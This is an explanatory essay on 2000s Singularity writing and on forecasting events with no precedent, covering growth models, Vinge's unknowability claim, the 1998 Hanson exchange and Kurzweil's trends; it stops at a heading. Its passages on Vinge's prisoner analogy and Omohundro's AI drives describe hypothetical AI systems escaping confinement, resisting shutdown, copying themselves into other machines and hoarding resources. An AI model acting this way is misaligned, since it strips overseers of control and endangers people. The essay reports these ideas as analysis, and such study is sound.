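# Metaphor in Singularity writing of the 2000s, and forecasting events with no historical analogue

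## What the Singularity writers claimed, and what "no historical analogue" means

The technological Singularity is a supposed point in the near future at which smarter-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and human affairs change beyond recognition. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. It reached a wider public around 2000, largely through the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who described it using metaphors of black holes, walls, explosions and awakenings. Writers disagree about which part of the definition matters most, and some critics would drop the word. "The transition" is a neutral name for the change, whatever its speed or form.

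If the transition comes, it will be the first of its kind, so there are no earlier cases to consult. Before anyone can judge whether the Singularity writers were right, they need to decide what could count as evidence about an unprecedented event.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of runaway progress is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find it in the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

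The term "singularity" goes back to an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's summary and gives neither the date of the conversation nor von Neumann's exact words. It follows a remark by von Neumann that he feared people might one day lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things. The passage does not mention intelligent machines, but *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) treats Ulam's sentence as the canonical definition of the term.

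The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. His argument does not specify how much better each new machine would be than the last, or how long each round of design would take.

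Vinge applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes his January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes its central sentence in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*: once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge was confident about the outcome, but Fisher and Severini report that he wrote that nobody could yet predict the technical process and that this was not important.

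Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) filled in much of what he had left out. He named four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good and Ulam's account of von Neumann, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

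In the same essay, Vinge conceded that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware performance would then level off early in the new century because people could not automate design, and the world would have a golden age of very powerful machines in which nothing ever woke up. In a 1995 *Wired* article, excerpted in Elon University's archive of predictions, he argued that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, they will soon make, or cause to be made, smarter ones. That, he wrote, would end the human era, and what follows is unknowable.

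Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) focuses instead on a long-run trend. According to Fisher and Severini's summary, Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves exponentially for a while and then levels off in an S-curve. But new technologies build on old ones, he argues, so successive S-curves add up to one long exponential, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. He traces that curve from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life, brains and tools, to a Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

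AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers now seldom use it. Some heads of AI companies still do. Klainerman cites Elon Musk, who said in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, who said a few months later that humanity was past that horizon.

### Three claims under one word

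By 2007 the word "Singularity" had so many meanings that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted its users into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

The Accelerating Change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that people wrongly expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past decades did. In its view, the coming decades will bring more, because technological advances speed up further advances. In the strong version, technological change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

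Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ from the present in kind, not just in having better gadgets. The strong version adds that nobody can predict how it will differ. A person would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to know where it would move, and by the same reasoning only a superhuman mind could foresee what superhuman minds will do.

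Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. It holds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process quickly produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it reaches a physical limit.

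The three core claims are compatible. Accelerating technology brings smarter minds sooner, smarter minds accelerate technology further, and both make for a strange future. But the strong versions of these claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because it predicts a world shaped by superhuman minds. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would make progress much faster than Moore's law.

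Yudkowsky does not spell out the clash between the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, which is milder than the other two. The Intelligence Explosion predicts that the ascent will be fast and will end in superintelligence. This contradicts the Event Horizon claim that what happens after machines overtake people is "absolutely unpredictable". But a more moderate follower of Vinge could accept the prediction, because one can expect a process to be quick without having any idea what its products will do.

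Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term, with three main groups that match Yudkowsky's. One of the others nearly reverses the usual meaning by placing the singularity at the inflexion point of an S-curve, where progress begins to slow down. Sandberg also observed that many writers, including Vinge, combine several meanings. Vinge's 1993 essay takes its dates from a hardware trend, its speed from machines that build better machines, and its conclusion from the limits of human understanding. Evidence for the hardware trend does not by itself support the claims about self-improving machines or the limits of human understanding, since chips could double in power on schedule for decades without any machine improving its own design.

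### The growth equation

Disputes about how fast the transition would go turn largely on one equation:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+b)

Here x is the amount of whatever is growing, such as knowledge, population, economic output or the capability of machines. The left side, dx/dt, is the speed at which x grows, k is a positive constant that sets the general pace, and b measures how strongly growth reinforces itself. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^b. As x increases, this rate stays constant if b is zero, rises if b is positive and falls if b is negative.

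Doubling times show how much hangs on this. Suppose that in every case the first doubling takes ten years.

| Value of b | Length of successive doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| b = −1 | 10, 20, 40, 80 … | about 10,000 years |
| b = 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 100 years |
| b = 1 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | one week short of 20 years |

When b is zero, growth is exponential. Every doubling takes the same time, and x becomes enormous but is finite at every date. No point on the curve is special. Rescaling the chart's axis moves the "knee" where the curve seems to turn sharply upward.

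With b above zero, growth is hyperbolic. In the last row of the table, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 20 years (10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20). The formula therefore reaches infinity at year 20 and has no value after it. In general, growth that starts from a value x₀ becomes infinite after a time of 1/(b·k·x₀^b). Even weak feedback is enough. With b at only 0.1 and the same first doubling of ten years, the formula reaches infinity at about year 149. Sandberg describes a well-known model with b equal to 1, published by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993. In this model, more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its own square.

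When b is below zero, x keeps growing but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. At b = −1, x grows linearly, and at b = −½ it grows with the square of time. We would expect this pattern if each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

Only the hyperbolic case contains a singularity in the literal, mathematical sense, a date at which the formula breaks down because its value becomes infinite. Growth can outrun every exponential without reaching a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works through an example that the simple equation does not cover, in which the speed of growth is proportional to x times the logarithm of x. The result is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially, and it is finite at every date.

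Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" as one meaning of the singularity but comments that few people, if any, find it plausible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses the same doubt about people who now model self-improving AI. These modelers take an infinity in a model as a sign that something outside the model must intervene before the predicted date, though the model may still describe the earlier years well. Vinge's notes for a conference talk (*Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*) likewise explain a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

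The three schools make different claims in terms of the equation. A smooth exponential has b at zero, and nothing in the curve picks out a particular year, so a forecaster who dates the Singularity by it has to choose a threshold. The Event Horizon makes no claim about b. The Intelligence Explosion need not be hyperbolic, because a chain reaction in which every link takes the same time is an ordinary exponential with a very large k. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth has a vertical asymptote only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks towards zero. Good's essay gave no figures that could distinguish these cases. If each machine found its successor much harder to design than the last, machines would still design better machines, as Good described, but b would be negative.

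### Forecasting without a precedent

Ordinary forecasts rely on past events. Suppose a family wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready in six weeks. The builder lists the jobs, estimates the days for each and gets a total of six weeks. Forecasting this way, from the causes at work in the case at hand, is called taking the inside view. A neighbour instead takes the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. Fourteen of the builder's last twenty kitchens took longer than six weeks, so the neighbour puts the chance of a late finish at about 70%. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster groups with the new one, and the 70% is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome within that set.

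The outside view accounts for delays that nobody thought to list. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which past cases to compare. If only four of the twenty kitchens were in houses as old as the family's, and all four ran late, the neighbour has to decide whether twenty loosely similar cases are a better guide than four close ones.

For some questions, forecasters can use a stable trend in place of a base rate. A city that has grown by 2% a year for decades will probably grow by about 2% next year, and a planner can forecast this without a theory of why people move there.

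The transition offers little of either. No machine has yet overtaken its makers in every intellectual activity, so a forecaster has no earlier cases in which to count how often this led to an explosion and how often to nothing much. This lack of cases does not show that an explosion is unlikely. Trends exist, especially in hardware, but human engineers produced them, and the claim is that something other than human engineers will take over. The trends are therefore least reliable at the point where the forecaster needs them. That leaves the inside view. Good's argument is an example, and it is like a builder's list for fitting a kitchen when nobody has ever fitted one.

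Klainerman presses this point against Vinge, whose prediction he describes as one of an entirely novel system with no known counterpart in the physical world. But people who deny that the transition has a precedent still find it hard to reason about it without one, and Klainerman compares it to biologists' attempts to make self-replicating life out of ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, biologists can produce many of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another, and Klainerman expects self-sustaining machine improvement to be harder still. The comparison is a fair warning about effort, but it is a single, unfinished case that a sceptic picked for its resemblance in one respect, autonomy.

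Vinge's notes of 2005 list some possible analogues for the Singularity: the printing press, agriculture, fire, the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, and the beginning of life on Earth. He thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest. If we group the Singularity with the printing press, the reference class is important inventions, which has many members, none of which ended the human era. The rise of humankind would be the only member of its class, so nobody could compute a frequency from it.

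An event has no historical analogue if no past event is similar enough to it, in the respects that matter, to support an inference about it. Every event is new in some respect, but past elections can still inform a forecast of one between two candidates who have never faced each other. Whether an analogue is missing depends on the question and on how the event is new. In the 1993 essay, Vinge claimed three kinds of novelty without separating them.

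He claimed novelty in size when he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Novelty in size alone is the least troublesome kind for forecasting. An engineer can estimate the chance of a record flood from smaller floods, because the same rain and the same valley produce both. The risk is that the pattern may not hold beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

Vinge also expected the runaway to go faster than any technical revolution so far. An event can be unprecedented in its speed even if its effects are familiar. If a century of industrialisation happened in ten years, historians could predict most of the effects, such as the growth of cities and the ruin of old trades. They would know much less about how laws, schools and families would cope with the faster change, since people had time to adjust in every earlier case.

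Novelty in kind is harder to handle than novelty in size or speed. Vinge wrote that the new regime would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. In the growth equation, novelty in size means a value of x larger than any on record, and novelty in speed means a growth rate faster than any on record. Novelty in kind means that the equation may stop applying, or that x may no longer measure what people care about. More data from before the change would not solve this problem, because it would come from a world in which human minds made all the decisions.

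The Singularity writers emphasized different things. Kurzweil's curve shows an enormous, fast transition, but he believes the law governing it has held since the Big Bang, so he feels able to give a date. Vinge emphasized that the change would be new in kind. When asked what would happen a month or two after the event, or a day or two, he answered that he had "only analogies to point to".

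## Vinge's view that no one can see past the transition

Vinge offered only analogies for the world after the transition because he thought nobody could have anything better. He never wrote his reasons out as a formal argument, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Human minds have directed all technical and social progress so far.
2. Forecasts of technology and society therefore rest on a model of how people think and what they want.
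3. Minds well beyond the human level would find means that people cannot work out, and might pursue ends that people cannot imagine.
4. Once such minds direct events, a model of people no longer describes whoever is in charge, and forecasts that depend on it fail.

Someone who forecasts how a new medicine will spread assumes that patients want to live, companies want to sell and regulators dislike scandal. Forecasters seldom state such assumptions, because they have held in every recorded society, all of which consisted of people with the same kind of brain.

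Vinge supported the third step with an analogy to the difference between humans and animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the world itself. Humans can imagine what would happen if they did this or that, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open an equally wide gap between themselves and humans.

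The Deep Blue example gives a more exact reason, which is that only an equally strong player could know where the program will move. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand on paper. That is true in principle, but the person would be running Deep Blue very slowly, and nobody can do this for a machine that does not exist yet. So no amount of data removes the limit on exact predictions. Vinge's conclusion was much broader, since it covered the whole world after the transition.

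### Fast minds and deep minds

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had perhaps felt the problem first. Those who tried to tell specific stories about what technology might do ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set superhuman beings millions of years away, but by 1993 their careful extrapolations placed such beings in the near future. Even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to those beings rather than to humans.

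A character cannot have a better idea than the author can think of, a rule called Vinge's Law on Arbital. A novelist can make a character think faster than the author by spending a month on a retort the character makes in a second, or by deciding the solution to a mystery before planting the clues. But the character still cannot have a thought that the author could never have had.

Vinge drew a similar line between two kinds of superhuman mind. He was arguing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who believed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who could use the time to plan an escape. Vinge called this speed-up "weak superhumanity". To explain "strong superhumanity",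 he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

A forecaster can say something about the prisoner, because the prisoner is a person with a great deal of time. The fast dog is meant to show that extra time cannot make up for every missing ability. The argument for unknowability also depends on humans lacking an ability of this kind, which the example does not show. Vinge granted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he believed that thinking about it would give the best guesses about the world after the transition.

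Vinge's own guesses were fairly detailed. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. He thought the usual ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, since they assume separate individuals who stay the same. He also listed possible fates for humanity, including extinction and a world in which minds of human ability do menial work inside machines. He apparently did not believe, then, that nothing could be known about life after the transition. But in *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) admitted that he usually prefaced his speculations by saying he had no business making them.

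Vinge's analogies also implied different outcomes. In a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies to critics two years later, he wrote that many people feared the post-human era because they reasoned from how humans treat animals. If the new minds treat humans the same way, humans have much to fear. Vinge preferred to compare the era with bacteria, which pass genes across a very wide range of types, so that the losers in a competition often contribute to later solutions. He also compared it with business corporations, whose knowledge can outlast their failure. If these comparisons hold, humans may survive as parts of something larger, but without a lasting self. Vinge thought this outcome more appropriate to the era, but his general argument gives no reason to prefer it.

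### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea properly. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, and Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join a discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about using technology to improve human beings.

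Vinge was used to hearing that machines would never match people. In this exchange, he noticed, the commentators most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. They were sympathetic, and most thought superhuman machines were possible, so the exchange tests the claim about unknowability better than the claim that such machines will come.

Bostrom complained that writers used "the singularity" for at least three separate things: extremely fast technical progress (which he called verticality), the emergence of minds greater than human ones (superintelligence), and people's inability to foresee what follows (unpredictability). Vinge appeared to believe all three would happen, but it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, one could say either that a Singularity had occurred and Vinge was partly wrong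 about it, or that no Singularity had occurred. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not misunderstand each other.

He thought it a mistake to make unpredictability part of the definition. He took the claim to mean that knowing anything about the later world was impossible, which is much stronger than saying that people now know little about it. It would also have the strange practical consequence that nobody had a reason to try to make the transition go well, since nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world afterward.

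Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. And because people would build the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would shape the world. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people were likely to hold at the time, and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each one. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once events were on one of these tracks, they would follow it to the end.

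He acknowledged that this might not help a forecaster much. Someone might know that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure and still have no idea what arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or what living in such a world would feel like. He allowed that, in that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish.

The forecast from values works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom assumed that they would unless they made a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, the list of influential people's values is a poor guide to the future. The prediction about space is more reliable because it depends less on the machine's values. Matter and energy are useful for almost any large project, including one that the builders never intended.

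Nielsen made a different objection to the word "unknowable". He took it to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Nobody knew who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but it was reasonable to give Bill Clinton a much higher chance than Bob Dole. On this view, predicting means giving different futures different probabilities, and one way to do that is to rule some of them out. Physics already rules out signals faster than light, and in 1982 researchers used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Both limits would apply to a superhuman mind. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which is what most people would want to know.

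### Goldfish and insects

Hanson criticized the comparison that the unknowability claim relied on most, that people would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people. The comparison assumes that intelligence forms a single scale and that no creature can understand one much higher on it. Hanson thought the ability to think abstractly mattered more. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly, whereas humans have general language and can reason about things they have never met, including other kinds of mind. How well one mind understands another should then depend on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. He added that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one person.

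He did not claim that the future was clear. Where Vinge saw a wall, Hanson saw the view fading "into a fog of possibilities, as usual". A wall tells a forecaster to stop at a certain date, while fog only makes forecasts less reliable with distance. Hanson complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many people who might otherwise have thought seriously about the later world, and that Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked those who tried. (Hanson also doubted that smarter machines would improve themselves ever faster, because improvement gets harder as the easy gains run out.)

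Vinge admitted that he had no decisive reply to Hanson's argument about abstraction. The argument is strongest against the idea that people could understand nothing. It leaves open whether they could understand enough in time to be useful, since being able to follow explanations helps little if each one takes a lifetime to read.

The programmer Hal Finney used the comparison with lower animals to argue that posthuman behaviour might be partly predictable. In a post included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he pointed out that insects probably do not understand anything in the human sense, so their failure to understand people proves little. A fairer question is whether an insect's built-in model of the world works when that world includes a human. Butterflies treat people as large animals to avoid, which is often right, and lice and cockroaches do very well around humans. Finney concluded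 that people might likewise predict the aspects of posthuman behaviour that they can express in their own terms, and miss nearly everything else. What they miss could still kill them, just as insecticide can kill an insect whose model does not include it.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge replied by reducing his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he said that a more level-headed view like Hanson's had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

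Vinge even sketched a superhuman mind that people might understand fairly well. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of the whole, and creativity and much else depend on the rest. A superhuman mind might have a similar self-aware part, not much deeper than a person's, on top of a far larger unconscious part. It would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

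Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and moved the dispute to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that humanity's descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. When Vinge then repeated his two statements and said that they left the form of the later world open, Hanson gave up on the exchange and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

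That verdict is a little harsh. Vinge still held that the change would be different in kind from earlier ones, and he defended the point when another participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed calling the Singularity a horizon, because a horizon recedes as the traveller advances and people whose own intelligence was growing would always be able to see some way ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience it like that. He kept the word "Singularity" partly because the horizon metaphor implies that the traveller who arrives is the same one who set out. He pointed out that a human embryo grows into a child without a break, but nobody would describe this as an embryo seeing further. So his claim that no one can see past the transition applies to people as they are now, and might not apply to whatever some of them become.

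With this weaker claim, Vinge can no longer dismiss every forecast about the later world, and each forecast has to be judged on its own reasons. The argument from Deep Blue still supports his view that nobody will foresee the particular inventions and methods of superhuman minds. Vinge (2005) kept to the milder wording in his later talk notes, describing what lies beyond a singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

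"Less understandable" can mean that people cannot predict an advance, or that they cannot follow it even after someone explains it. Earlier inventions were often hard to predict and easy enough to explain. Nobody in 1700 foresaw the telephone, but a patient engineer could have explained one to an educated person of that year. If superhuman advances were only hard to predict, they would resemble past advances more than Vinge supposed. Chess offers some evidence on both meanings, because machines have played it better than people for decades.

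### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any given position he would guess the best move he could find, whichever man was playing. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't help him predict the next move, but it does lead him to expect that Kasparov will probably win. A loss or a draw would be evidence against that belief.

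Yudkowsky also gives an everyday example. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a different route. People make most predictions by working through the steps that lead to the outcome. An astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be in a century, for example, starts with their present positions and calculates forward. Yudkowsky can skip the steps because he knows where the driver wants to go and trusts the driver to be able to get there.

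Yudkowsky's other post of that year, *Expected Creative Surprises*, distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from plain ignorance. Suppose a chess computer picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he would give to each of Kasparov's possible moves. If those probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that moves he rates at 10% occur about 10% of the time, he is as uncertain about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's. But the computer will occasionally play a terrible move by chance, so he expects it to be much weaker than Kasparov. Against a player who really is better than him, he adds, an unexpected move makes him more confident that he is about to lose.

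Surprise alone does not support that conclusion. One reader replied that an opponent who moves at random is surprising too, and that each absurd move should make Yudkowsky more confident of winning. A forecaster must already know something about the opponent's skill and aims to tell what a surprising move implies about the outcome. Another reader thought the whole puzzle was ordinary engineering. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months without knowing when the heating will switch on, because the device keeps correcting for the weather. The comparison is apt, and it shows that this way of predicting works for any system that reliably steers towards a known target, whether or not the system is clever.

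Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives this name to the state of mind of a forecaster who becomes less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of their result. The same uncertainty arises in the feedback loop that Good described, in which a machine designs a smarter successor. The machine cannot foresee the successor's exact actions any better than a weak chess player can foresee Deep Blue's, so it must use more general grounds to decide whether to approve the design.

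This kind of forecasting is easier in chess than it would be for the transition, because the rules define winning, the players have long records, and the game stays on the board. In an example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice facing a strong program cannot imagine all the moves it might make, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the pieces. In Vinge's prisoner example, by contrast, the captors wrongly assume that the contest is confined to the house. A forecaster who does not know what a superhuman mind wants can use this method to predict only that the mind will probably achieve its goals, whatever they are.

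### Aims that different minds might share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to fill part of this gap in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued, without trying to guess the final goals of advanced AI systems, that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, which he called drives, because those aims help with nearly any goal. A system with a goal has a reason to improve its abilities and acquire resources. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can achieve nothing while off, and to keep its goals from changing, because a future version with other goals would stop working towards the present ones.

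Omohundro's example was a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody needs to give it a wish for survival or power, because both help it win more games. Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space follows the same reasoning.

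If Omohundro is right, people can predict something important about minds far beyond their own, and Vinge's third step is too strong. Omohundro predicts that a machine will seek resources, but not which ones or by what means, so Vinge's point about exact actions still holds. The prediction also assumes that advanced systems will behave like the rational agents of economic theory, who consistently pursue a definite goal. A system with modest or conflicting goals, or one that cares about finishing a task and then stops, might show the drives weakly or hardly at all. Ten years earlier, Nielsen had remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He thought very intelligent beings might have neither the wish nor the capacity to control everything. Omohundro could answer that Feynman was one person among many equals, with a short life and much else to do. Omohundro's drives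 are tendencies that designers or circumstances can counteract, which makes them harder to refute than a prediction with a date.

### Explaining superhuman play

Researchers can test whether people can understand a superhuman method once they have seen it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did so in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), using DeepMind's program AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Some of what it learned might therefore be unknown to human players.

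The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a pattern that is present when the program prefers one plan and weaker or absent when it considers an inferior one. They then filtered the candidates, first for teachability and then for novelty. A concept was teachable if another network that lacked it could learn it from example positions. The researchers judged novelty by comparing the patterns in AlphaZero's own games with those in human games.

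Four top grandmasters then worked through chess puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts. They first solved a set of positions unaided, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's choices and calculations, and finally solved new positions on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the final round than in the first, though some improved more than others.

This result favours Hanson's view over the goldfish comparison. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from a much stronger player's worked examples without a verbal explanation, which a goldfish could not do with any human skill. The evidence is still thin, because only four people took part and some of their improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The filter for teachability also removed concepts that another network could not learn, so the experiment cannot show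 how much of AlphaZero's play lies beyond human understanding.

The grandmasters had advantages that people might lack after the transition. They had spent their lives on the game, they could study a position for as long as they needed, and they knew that every move they saw was an attempt to win at chess.

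## Kurzweil's view that trends date the transition

Kurzweil claims to know roughly how much computing a dollar will buy by 2040, but not which inventions will make the computers of that time fast. Similarly, a weak chess player can be confident that Kasparov will win without knowing how. Kurzweil bases his forecast on the amount of computing a dollar buys, which followed a regular curve for a century while engineers replaced the underlying machines several times.

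Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, blames most bad forecasts on what he calls the intuitive linear view, the habit of assuming that progress will continue at its present pace. He uses the human genome as a counterexample. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics thought the whole job would take a century or longer. But if the pace doubles every year, the job is finished in the fourteenth year. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

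### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law applies to what he calls evolutionary processes, which use the results of each stage to build the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers make the next improvement come sooner. A technology that becomes more useful also attracts more money, which raises the growth rate further. Kurzweil counts biological evolution as one of these processes and regards technology as its continuation.

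Sceptics object that exponential growth always exhausts some resource, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil agrees that growth in any single technique levels off in an S-curve, but he argues that a new technique then takes over. Computing had changed techniques four times by 2001, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 American census to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits replacing flat chips.

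Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. For each one, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards because growth was speeding up. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

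He explains the curve with a small model, which he restates in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. He assumes that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that power. Knowledge then grows exponentially, which is the case b = 0 in the growth equation. He then adds the assumption that spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds up the gain in knowledge. The percentage growth rate now rises exponentially too, which gives a double exponential. In the growth equation, b is still zero, but k increases over time.

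Kurzweil also considered equations with b above zero, which reach infinity at a finite date. He rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because his data matched a double exponential.

The formula that he matched to the twentieth-century machines is:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives these values and doubling times:

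| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 27 months |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | about 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | about 10^26 | 8 months |

The values up to 2000 summarise real machines, while the later ones depend on doubling times continuing to shrink for another half-century. In Kurzweil's model, growing budgets cause the shrinking, so spending on computers would also have to keep growing exponentially.

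### How Kurzweil reaches 2029

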